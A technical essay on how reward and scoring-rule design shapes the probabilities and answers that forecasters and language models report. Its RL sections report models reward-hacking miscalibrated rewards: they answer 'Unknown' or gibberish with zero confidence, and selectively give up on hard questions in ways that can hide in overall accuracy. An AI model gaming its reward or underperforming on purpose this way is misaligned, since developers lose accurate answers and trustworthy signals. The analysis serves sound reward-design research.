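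The practical benefit is less certain than the proof. Ahmadian and colleagues found that choosing models by the penalised scores raised F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.03 to 8.6 points across nine datasets. In the 2026 tests, F1 also rose with the penalty on ten-class image problems, but the increase was too small to distinguish from noise, and a 47-class problem showed no such pattern.

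### A bonus for the right range

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same construction to reward an AI forecaster in *GPU Forecasters*. They train a language model to predict how fast a rewritten program will run on a graphics chip compared with a reference version, so that engineers need not time every candidate. The model divides its probability among eight ranges, from at least four times slower to more than four times faster. It earns 1 point if its predicted range is correct, plus a proper score for the eight probabilities. The proper score is either the Brier score or a ranked score that penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

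With the extra point, the reward is strictly proper for the probabilities on either of two readings of "predicted range", as long as the scoring program resolves a tie to a single range. The paper defines the predicted range as the one with the highest probability, which makes the point an accuracy bonus of the kind just described. However, the form that the model fills in has a separate field for the predicted range beside the eight probabilities. If the program reads that field, the point doesn't depend on the probabilities, and the model does best by entering the most likely range there and its honest probabilities elsewhere. Ties aren't a problem in this case because the field holds only one number.

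Khan and colleagues trained one model with each version of the reward for 20 steps. Compared with the untrained model's calibration error of 0.441, rewarding correctness alone lowered the error by 0.031, and rewarding correctness plus the Brier score lowered it by 0.106. Training on correctness alone also made high confidence a worse guide to which forecasts were close, while adding the Brier score made it a better guide than before training. This fits the theory, because the model earns the same point for correctness whether it gives the correct range 30% or 99%, provided that range comes first.

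The ranked score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but adding it lowered the calibration error by only 0.025, less than rewarding correctness alone did. All three rewards also made the predicted speeds less accurate on average. Each reward was tested in only one short run, so these differences are weak evidence about the scores in general, but they show that a truthful optimum does not guarantee well-calibrated forecasts after 20 steps.

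### Paying for bold calls that come true

Designers may also want to reward confident forecasts that prove right. Suppose the reward is the Brier reward plus 0.05 whenever the forecaster reports at least 80% and the event happens. A forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.01 in expected Brier reward by reporting 0.8 but gains 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 in expected bonus. For a belief q below 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives a higher expected reward than reporting q if (0.8 − q)² is less than 0.05q, which holds for beliefs from about 0.62 up to 0.8. Forecasters with these beliefs all report 80%, so no one reports anything between 63% and 79%. Forecasters with beliefs above 80% still report them honestly, because those reports already qualify for the bonus.

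The problem is that a wrong bold forecast carries no extra penalty. The proper version adds 0.05(y − 0.8) to the score for any report of at least 80%, so the forecaster gains 0.01 if the event happens and loses 0.04 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects 0.05(q − 0.8) from this term. That is negative when q is below 80% and positive when it is above, so only forecasters who would report at least 80% anyway expect to gain from it.

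| Belief | Report | Brier alone | Plus 0.05 if bold and right | Plus 0.05(y − 0.8) if bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | **−0.210** | −0.210 | **−0.210** |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.220 | **−0.185** | −0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.100 | −0.055 | −0.095 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | **−0.090** | **−0.045** | **−0.085** |

At a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong call must be t/(1 − t) times the bonus for a right one. That is 4 times the bonus at 80%, 9 times at 90% and 99 times at 99%. A designer who keeps the full bonus of 0.05 at 80% must therefore subtract 0.20 for a wrong call. The threshold score of Dimitriadis and colleagues has the same ratio, which they interpret as suiting a user whose economic loss from a false alarm is t/(1 − t) times the loss from a missed event. By choosing 80%, the designer gives extra weight to users who lose four times as much from a false alarm as from a missed event.

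The method also works for prizes that rise smoothly. Pruss proves that any "yes" payoff that never falls as the report rises has a matching "no" payoff that makes the pair proper. Designers can therefore choose almost any prizes for confident correct forecasts, but that choice determines the penalties for wrong ones. If the "yes" payoff is simply p, the matching "no" payoff is p + log(1 − p), which is −0.19 for a report of 50%, −1.40 for 90% and −3.62 for 99%. Tan and colleagues use this pair as one of their rewards.

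Penalties that rise too slowly with confidence still reward exaggeration. SEVA's confidence term adds 0.15 per unit of stated confidence for a right verdict and subtracts 0.10 per unit for a wrong one. If a model believes its verdict with probability q, the expected reward from this term alone is 0.25q − 0.10 per unit of confidence, so the model does best by stating 100% confidence whenever q is above 40%.

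Even a strictly proper pair can penalize some errors more than others. Under the pair that Tan and colleagues use, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.130 by reporting 0.9 but only 0.047 by reporting 0.5. Honest reporting is still optimal, but a model that has not fully learned it loses less by erring low. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such lopsided rewards tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty, compared with models trained on their other rewards.

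### Paying for boldness itself

A designer who dislikes reports near 50% might add 0.2 times the report's distance from 50% to the Brier reward. Because this bonus depends only on the report, it must distort forecasts. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a reward of −0.17 from reporting 70% and −0.16 from the best report, 80%. In general, the best report is 10 percentage points further from 50% than the belief, except that forecasters who believe 90% or more report 100%, and those who believe 10% or less report 0%. No forecaster reports strictly between 40% and 60%. Someone who believes exactly 50% is indifferent between reporting 40% and 60%, so a tiny change in the evidence can move the forecast by 20 points.

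An entropy penalty has a similar purpose. Entropy measures how spread out a forecast is. For a yes/no event it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0.69 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The next table gives the best reports when the designer adds the distance bonus or subtracts 0.2 times the entropy.

| Belief | Brier, distance bonus | Log, distance bonus | Brier, entropy penalty | Log, entropy penalty |
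|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.93 |

When an entropy penalty is added to the Brier reward, a forecaster who believes 50% should still report 50%, but the best report for any belief above about 65% is 100%. As the report nears 100%, entropy falls ever more steeply, while the expected Brier loss from raising the report further grows only at a bounded rate. The log reward keeps the report below 100% for any belief short of certainty, because its expected loss grows steeply enough near 100% to outweigh the drop in entropy.

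A boldness bonus can look like a calibration term. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on models trained to agree with users, proposes protecting calibration by adding −|p − y| to the reward, where p is the model's confidence in its chosen option and y is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. This term, the distance score, equals the Brier reward minus a penalty for reporting uncertainty. If a designer adds half of it to a full Brier reward, a model that is 70% confident maximizes its expected reward by reporting 80%, and a model that is more than 83% confident does so by reporting 100%.

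Focal loss, which trains many image classifiers, distorts in the opposite direction. It multiplies the log penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the true class, so forecasts that are already confident and right get less weight. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that this loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, and gives a formula that recovers the belief from the report. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) explains why the resulting forecasts have higher entropy than those from the log score. With γ = 2, a belief of 0.7 leads to a report of about 0.58 and a belief of 0.9 to about 0.69. Higher beliefs still lead to higher reports, but anyone who takes the reports at face value will greatly underestimate how confident the forecaster should be.

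Reinforcement learning has its own "entropy bonus", which concerns the model's choice of words rather than the probability it reports. The best-report calculation does not apply to this bonus, but the bonus can still affect confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that lowering this entropy made models more overconfident in their answers, and that raising it reduced the overconfidence.

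### How much harm does a small bonus do?

A bonus that is small compared with the rest of the reward can still be large compared with the loss from misreporting. Under the Brier reward, misreporting a probability by 10 percentage points lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. This table shows what three of the patches do at different sizes when added to the Brier reward.

| Size b | Prize b for right calls at 80% or more: beliefs reported as 80% | b times distance from 50%: shift in report | Entropy penalty of weight b: beliefs reported as 100% |
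|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% to 80% | 10 points | above 65% |
| 0.05 | 62% to 80% | 2.5 points | above 88% |
| 0.01 | 72% to 80% | 0.5 points | above 97% |
| 0.001 | 77% to 80% | 0.05 points | above 99.6% |

The reply is largely right for the distance bonus. The shift is b/2, so a weight of 0.01 moves most forecasts by half a percentage point, which few readers would notice. The reply is much weaker for the threshold prize, where the range of pooled beliefs is about √(0.8b) wide. Making the prize 100 times smaller therefore makes the range only about 10 times narrower. Even a prize of 0.001 removes every report between 78% and 79%.

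Shrinking a boldness bonus also shrinks its benefit, because the bonus discourages reports of 50% only by making another report score higher. At a weight of 0.01, a forecaster who believes 50% reports 50.5% or 49.5%, which is no more informative. At a weight of 0.2, both lazy and honest reports near 50% disappear.

Fair bets can discourage forecasters from hedging at 50% without penalizing those who believe 50%. A designer could add a bonus of y − 0.6 for reports of at least 60% and 0.4 − y for reports of at most 40%, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 50% then gives up an extra 0.1 in expected reward, while one who believes 50% still does best by reporting 50%.

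## What changes when the model chooses its own answer and states its confidence?

A forecaster who gives a probability for a 4% rise in consumer prices can't change what counts as a "yes". Other questions require the model to supply the answer itself. A sample question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model writes a name and states its confidence, p, that the name is right. The outcome, y, is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. The belief, q, is now the probability that the chosen answer is right, so q depends on which answer the model chooses. For example, q might be 40% for a careful guess, but it is 0 for "Unknown".

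A payment that depends only on the outcome is always safe when the model can't influence the event being forecast. When the model chooses its own answer, that choice affects the outcome, so the same payment can determine whether the model tries to answer at all.

### Why a wrong answer can earn more

Suppose the best name the model can find has a 40% chance of being right. Under the Brier reward alone, giving that name with an honest confidence of 40% earns −0.24 on average, while writing "Unknown" with zero confidence earns exactly 0. In general, an answer with probability q of being right, given with honest confidence, earns −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.09 even at 90%. The model therefore does best by writing "Unknown" for every question it can't answer with certainty.

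The reward is still strictly proper for the confidence in whatever answer the model gives, so the model is truthful about a worthless answer.

At zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The Brier reward thus includes a penalty of 1 for being right, which higher confidence offsets. A forecaster can't avoid this penalty by changing its report on a fixed event, but a model that picks its own answer has an incentive to avoid it by answering incorrectly.

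Models learn to do this in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* took a model that had already learned to answer questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model switched to empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Its calibration error was also zero, so calibration alone would not have revealed the failure. Tan and colleagues trained models with either the Brier or the log reward alone on four sets of mathematics and reading questions and found accuracies of at most 0.03%.

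As a remedy, *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried applying the Brier reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, leaving the answer out of the update. Accuracy then held at 62.0%.

### Paying for the right answer as well

The paper's main proposal is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It adds 1 to the Brier reward when the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one −p², so the average reward is

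q² − (p − q)².

The second term is the usual Brier penalty for misreporting. The remaining term, q², increases with the chance of being right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its confidence honestly. In the example, the 40% name now earns 0.16, a 25% name earns 0.06, and "Unknown" still earns 0.

The next table gives the average reward for an honest answer under four reward functions. Where an entry is negative, the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0 in every column.

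| Chance the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then stated a confidence. The researchers tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

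| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier on the confidence part only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

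Compared with rewarding correctness alone, RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy. The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly every answer, as expected, since its reward did not depend on its stated confidence.

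Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the new reward rather than from the extra discussion of uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the different answers. Since only one can be right, honest confidences should total no more than 1. On HotpotQA the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it. The calibration error on those datasets was also large, at 0.21. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23. Truthful reporting is optimal under the reward in all these cases, so the remaining error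 reflects what the models learned rather than the reward's incentives.

### Why the log reward is different

If the log reward replaced the Brier reward, the best answer would no longer always be the most likely one, even though both rewards are strictly proper. A right answer would earn 1 + log p and a wrong one log(1 − p). Honest confidence would still be optimal for any given answer. But as the table shows, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.07 on average, less than a deliberately wrong one. The two break even when the honest answer has just under a 65% chance of being right.

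The penalty for being right also explains this. Under the Brier reward, the penalty is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 cancels it. Under the log reward, it grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no finite bonus would remove the break-even point. A bonus of 5 would lower that point to about 2%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows the effect in a small experiment. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1 with zero confidence, though −1 was never right. With so little information, the model's best guess usually had well under a 65% chance of being right. With the log reward plus 1 for correctness, the model answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. With RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

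The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07. The paper suggests that the outcome depends on the questions and model size. All the test questions also included both relevant paragraphs, so the incentive to give up was weakest on them.

### A test for any reward of this kind

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and the best available answer. They call the reward for a right answer f(p) and the reward for a wrong one g(p), and assume that both change smoothly with the stated confidence. The reward passes exactly when

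f′(p)/(p − 1) = g′(p)/p = h(p), with h(p) never positive, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

Where f or g has no value at exactly zero, the last condition uses the limit as confidence approaches zero.

The slope condition is the same as for a fixed event, with h equal to minus the weight w. The condition at zero confidence is new, and it ensures that a better answer never earns less than a worse one.

The average reward for an honest answer changes with its chance of being right, q, at the rate f(q) − g(q), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at that confidence. Under a proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the difference is smallest at zero. Checking that one point is therefore enough, because if right answers are rewarded at least as much as wrong ones there, they are at every confidence.

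| Reward | If right, f(p) | If wrong, g(p) | f − g at zero confidence | Best answer optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes, but any confidence earns the same |
| Brier alone | −(1 − p)² | −p² | −1 | No |
| Correctness + k × Brier | 1 − k(1 − p)² | −kp² | 1 − k | Only for k up to 1 |
| Correctness + k × log | 1 + k log p | k log(1 − p) | minus infinity | No, for any k above 0 |
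| Brier–log hybrid | p | p + log(1 − p) | 0 | Yes |

The third row shows that RLCR's Brier term already has the largest weight that works, which is 1. If a designer doubled that weight to improve calibration, the model would do better to give up whenever its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being correct. In general, for a weight k above 1, giving up is better when that chance is below 1 − 1/k, which is 9% for a weight of 1.1 and 75% for a weight of 4. By the same calculation, a larger bonus for correctness is always safe.

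Tan and colleagues also point out that the model can mix its best answer with deliberate failure. If its best answer has an 80% chance of being right, it can give that answer half the time and write gibberish otherwise, which gives it a 40% chance overall. The model can therefore reach any probability of being right below its best, so if a reward ever favours a lower probability, the model can earn more reward by answering worse on purpose.

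### Giving up on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under each reward to see whether models exploit these incentives. Their modified HotpotQA questions are "easy" when both relevant paragraphs are present, "medium" when one is and "hard" when neither is. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

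| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness + log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 42.6 | 31.4 |

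On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. We would expect this if the model gives up mainly where it is least likely to be right. The log reward, which has a higher break-even point, caused a larger drop at every difficulty level. Some of the models ended up writing "Unknown" with zero confidence.

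Selective giving up is harder to notice than a complete collapse. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may rise during training as the model improves on some questions while giving up on others. To detect this, a developer would need to compare the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained only on correctness.

The last row of the table shows how the confidence scale can make an unsafe reward safe. The models stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the scoring program converted 0 to 1/202. With the log reward weighted by 1/log 202 (about 0.19), a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence the model could state. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only on correctness.

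The theory predicts a model's incentives better than its behaviour after training. On hard BigMath problems, the correctness-trained model was right only 32% of the time, below the 50% break-even point for the doubled Brier weight, yet the model trained with that weight did just as well. On DeepMath, the doubled weight reduced accuracy to almost nothing, even on easy problems. The Brier–log hybrid passes the test, but its accuracy on DeepMath was only 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium and 29% on hard, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for correctness alone. The hybrid gives the model no incentive to answer badly, so the cause must lie in how the training went.

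### Rewards made from abstention thresholds

Another way to discourage bluffing is to let the model decline to answer, as in the quiz rule of Kalai and colleagues. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering beats abstaining only if q is above the threshold t.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's belief is above or below it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, equivalent to a 50% threshold. The resulting model was as accurate as the RLCR model, but its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of the model rewarded only for correctness. The model trained with abstention had never stated confidences during training, so the researchers asked for them afterwards and told it not to abstain.

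Averaging over many thresholds elicits the whole belief. Imagine that the model enters a series of quizzes on the same question, each with its own threshold, and that its stated confidence determines which ones it answers. A confidence of 70% means answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest. If m(t) is the weight on the quiz with threshold t, the total rewards are

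f(p) = ∫₀ᵖ m(t) dt and g(p) = −∫₀ᵖ m(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

Each quiz is one of Schervish's bets on a different scale, so honest confidence is again optimal. The model can also decline any quiz and earn 0. An answer that is more likely to be correct increases the expected profit in every quiz the model enters and makes more quizzes worth entering, so the model gains nothing by being wrong on purpose.

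Tan and colleagues, building on work by Wu and colleagues, show that familiar rewards can be written this way. Equal weights on all thresholds produce the Brier–log hybrid. Weights of 2(1 − t), which count lenient quizzes more than strict ones, produce RLCR exactly. The paper proves that every smooth reward that passes its test is an average of such quizzes plus one constant for a right answer and another for a wrong answer, where the constant for a right answer is at least as large. The Brier reward alone has the same quizzes as RLCR, but adds a constant of −1 for a right answer.

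A designer may also want the model to abstain below a chosen confidence, such as 30%. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting from f and g their values at that confidence. With RLCR, an honest answer then earns (q − 0.3)² on average. If abstaining counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns 0.09. An honest answer earns more than that only when q exceeds 60%, so the model would abstain below 60% instead of 30%. Setting m(t) to zero below 30% corrects the threshold. Every confidence up to 30% then earns 0, the same as abstaining, and only answers with more than a 30% chance of being correct have a positive expected reward. However, the reward no longer distinguishes between confidences below 30%.

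### A second bonus for the same target

Open-ended forecasting is a hard case for these rewards because even the best answer is often unlikely to be right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, for this task. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles. Another discarded faulty questions and removed clues to the answers, leaving about 52,000 questions. During training, the forecaster received up to five passages from news published at least a month before each question resolved. A smaller model checked whether the forecaster's answers matched the real outcomes.

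The researchers compared three rewards on 207 validation questions from July 2025. Rewarded for accuracy alone, the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than one that always stated zero confidence. Rewarded with what the paper calls the Brier score alone, the model improved in both accuracy and calibration, but it answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Adding 1 to this reward for a right answer cut these responses to about 4%. Accuracy rose further, and the Brier score was as good as before.

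The paper's name for the second reward, "Brier score", can be misleading because the reward is identical to the RLCR reward, according to the paper's appendix. It gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. These values come from applying the Brier rule to every possible answer and assuming that the model gives zero probability to all those it didn't name. A wrong answer then gives zero probability to the true outcome, which lowers the score by 1, so the formula includes a correctness bonus. The "Unknown" answers therefore appeared under a reward that already made the best answer optimal, and the patch that removed them was a second correctness bonus.

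For an honest answer, the average reward is q² with one bonus and q + q² with two. Both increase with q, and the penalty for misstating confidence is (p − q)² in both cases, so the best answer and the best confidence are the same under the two rewards. "Unknown" earns 0 under both, which is less than an honest guess with any chance of being right. The second bonus changed how strongly training pushed the model towards the best answer and confidence.

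The relative difference is greatest for answers that are unlikely to be right. An honest answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average with one bonus and 0.0525 with two, which is 21 times as much. At 40% the ratio is only 3.5. Suppose seven of eight sampled forecasts are "Unknown" with zero confidence and the eighth gives the right name with 5% confidence. The eighth forecast then earns 0.085 more than the group average with one bonus and 0.96 more with two. The researchers did not rescale these differences by the spread of the group's rewards, so the larger margin produced a correspondingly larger update. The paper gives the same explanation in general terms, which is that one bonus offers too little reward for correct low-confidence guesses, so the model stops exploring them.

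Overconfidence early in training may add to the problem. With one bonus, a guess earns 2pq − p² on average, where p is the stated confidence and q is the true chance of being correct. This is positive only if p is less than twice q. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 15% earns −0.0075 on average, so the model would do better to answer "Unknown", which earns 0. With two bonuses, the same guess earns 0.0425 on average, and guessing remains worthwhile up to a stated confidence of about 28%. In a related experiment, the untrained model averaged −0.009 under the one-bonus reward while answering 19.3% of questions correctly. Always answering "Unknown" would have scored slightly better from the start, and would have been easier to learn than good calibration.

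The final model was trained with two bonuses for open-ended questions. On 302 later questions from news sources not used in training, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

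## What do gates, floors and format penalties do to the best report?

Unlike a bonus, which adds to a score, a gate multiplies it, often by 1 if some condition holds and by 0 otherwise. A gate that depends only on the question, such as on its topic, doesn't change the best report because the forecaster can't affect the condition. A gate that depends on the report, the outcome or both usually does change the best report, and several common designs move it to 100%.

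### Gates that depend on the report

Suppose a designer who dislikes hedging sets the reward to 1 − (p − y)² for reports of at least 60% or at most 40%, and to 0 for reports in between. A forecaster who believes 50% gets 0 by saying so and 0.74 on average by saying 60%. Forecasters with beliefs between 50% and 60% therefore report 60%, and those with beliefs between 40% and 50% report 40%. A wider gate pools more beliefs into the same report. If the designer rewards only reports of at least 80% or at most 20%, forecasters with any belief from just above 50% up to 80% report 80%.

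Adding the constant 1 to an ungated Brier reward doesn't change the best report, but with a gate the constant matters a great deal. Gating the plain Brier reward, −(p − y)², reverses the result. Any report inside the band then earns exactly 0, while any report outside it has a negative expected reward unless the forecaster is certain. Even a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% therefore does best by reporting 50% or anything else inside the band. The next table compares these two gates with two others.

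| Reward outside the 40–60% band | Belief 50% | Belief 58% | Belief 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (p − y)² | 40% or 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.25 − (p − y)² | Anything in the band | 60% | 70% |
| −(p − y)² | Anything in the band | Anything in the band | Anything in the band |
| Brier reward minus that of the nearer edge | Anything in the band | Anything in the band | 70% |

The last gate is the only one under which a misreport never has a higher expected reward than an honest report. For a report above 60%, it subtracts the Brier reward that a 60% report would have earned on the same outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to earn 0.01 by reporting 70%, while one who believes 58% expects to earn −0.014 by reporting 70%. The score is weakly rather than strictly proper because all reports inside the band earn 0.

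### Weighting the outcomes

A designer who worries more about missed crises than false alarms might triple the reward whenever the event happens. As with the doubled Brier reward earlier, the best report is then the forecaster's belief after reweighting and rescaling, or the "tilted belief". For a weight of w on "yes" and a belief of q, the tilted belief is wq / (wq + 1 − q), whichever strictly proper score the designer starts from. With a weight of 3, a belief of 20% becomes 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. The weight triples the odds of "yes", so the best report is above 50% for any belief above 25%.

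Choosing training questions by their outcomes has the same effect. In Turtel and colleagues' 2026 data, 27% of the training questions resolved "yes". A designer who discarded "no" questions until the two kinds were equally common would in effect put a weight of 2.7 on "yes". The best report would then be 50% for a belief of 27% and 40% for a belief of 20%, even with a strictly proper reward on every remaining question.

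If the weight on "no" falls to zero, a forecast is scored only if the event happens, so the best report is 100% for anyone who thinks the event is possible at all. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in public judgements of forecasters. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". One of the paper's examples is the trial of Italian seismologists for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012, but they were cleared on appeal.

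Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes to show the effect on three forecasters. The first knew the predictable part of each outcome and gave the correct distribution. The second always gave the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but shifted every forecast upwards by two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. The table gives their average log rewards, so higher is better.

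| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | Proper score focused on the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | **−1.22** | −2.30 | **−0.164** |
| Long-run distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | **−1.88** | −2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the simulated forecasters could foresee most of each outcome, the correct forecast did best even on the extreme cases.

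Rewarding some reports and ignoring others can be unsafe, because a forecaster who knows which reports will count can choose among them. It is safe to group finished forecasts by report, for example to check that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

### Caring about extremes without distorting the forecast

The last column of the table comes from one of several proper scores that emphasise a chosen region and require a forecast with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that inflation will be below 3%, 40% that it will be between 3% and 4%, 15% between 4% and 5%, and 5% above 5%. The designer cares only about inflation above 4%.

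| Score | Best report for the two highest ranges |
|---|---|
| Log reward, counted only if inflation exceeds 4% | 75% and 25% |
| The same, after rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one | Any two probabilities in the ratio 3 to 1 |
| The rescaled score plus a log reward for whether inflation exceeds 4% | 15% and 5% |

Under the first score, the best report is the tilted belief, which puts no probability on inflation below 4%. Diks and colleagues proposed the other two scores in 2011. The second is proper but doesn't elicit the region's total probability, and the third elicits that total as well. Neither of these two depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining 80% between the two lower ranges.

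*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) turns this into a general recipe. The designer multiplies the forecast by the weights, rescales it to sum to one, applies any proper score and multiplies that score by the actual outcome's weight. If the designer also adds a strictly proper yes/no score for whether the outcome falls in the region, any misreport inside the region worsens the expected total score.

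Gneiting and Ranjan's 2011 method breaks the forecast into yes/no questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 3%, 4% or 5%, and gives each one a Brier score. It weights the questions rather than the answers, counting higher thresholds more heavily. The weights are fixed before anyone knows the outcome, so the total is a weighted sum of proper scores. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, a gap that *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) tries to fill.

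For a single yes/no event, a designer can emphasise rare events by changing the stakes on Schervish's bets. Beta(2,8), one of the five rewards that Turtel and colleagues compared in 2026, puts the largest stakes on bets priced near 12.5%. It therefore penalises small errors near 12.5% more heavily, relative to errors elsewhere, than the Brier reward does. Honest reporting remains optimal because each bet's stake depends on its price and not on the outcome.

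It is less clear whether weighting a score toward one region of outcomes is useful. Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores distinguish a correct forecast distribution from a wrong one. The ordinary log score generally did as well as the weighted scores or better, even when the focus was on extremes. They explain this with a standard theorem in statistics, which implies that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ordinary log score. Holzmann and Klar reply that this misses the purpose of weighting. Someone who cares only about high inflation may prefer a forecaster who predicts it well and other outcomes poorly, and an ordinary score can rank that forecaster last. By their argument, weighting suits a designer who is indifferent to errors outside the chosen region, and otherwise the ordinary score is enough.

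### Giving easy cases less weight

Focal loss is a gate that depends on both the report and the outcome. It multiplies the log penalty by (1 − p)^γ, which shrinks the penalty for forecasts that were confident and right. In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) calculate that with γ = 2, the best report for a belief of 80% is about 62%.

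Focal loss is provably a proper loss applied to a transformed report, and the same transformation recovers the belief from the report. For yes/no events, the transformation is nearly the same as multiplying the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 0.95γ + 0.85. With γ = 2, a report of 62% has its log-odds multiplied by 2.75, from 0.49 to 1.35, which corresponds to a belief of about 79%.

People use focal loss despite this distortion because it can improve calibration on new data. Classifiers trained with the log loss tend to be overconfident on cases they have not seen, and focal loss can offset this by favouring underconfidence. The two errors cancel only if they are about the same size. In the image experiments of *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, the best γ was 0 for the smallest network and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when the largest network had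 only a tenth of the data. On most of 30 other datasets, focal loss did worse than the log loss.

The same paper shows that focal loss favours underconfidence for yes/no events, except at 50% and at certainty. With 1,000 possible classes, it can instead favour overconfidence when no class is very likely.

### Paying for confidence only when the answer is right

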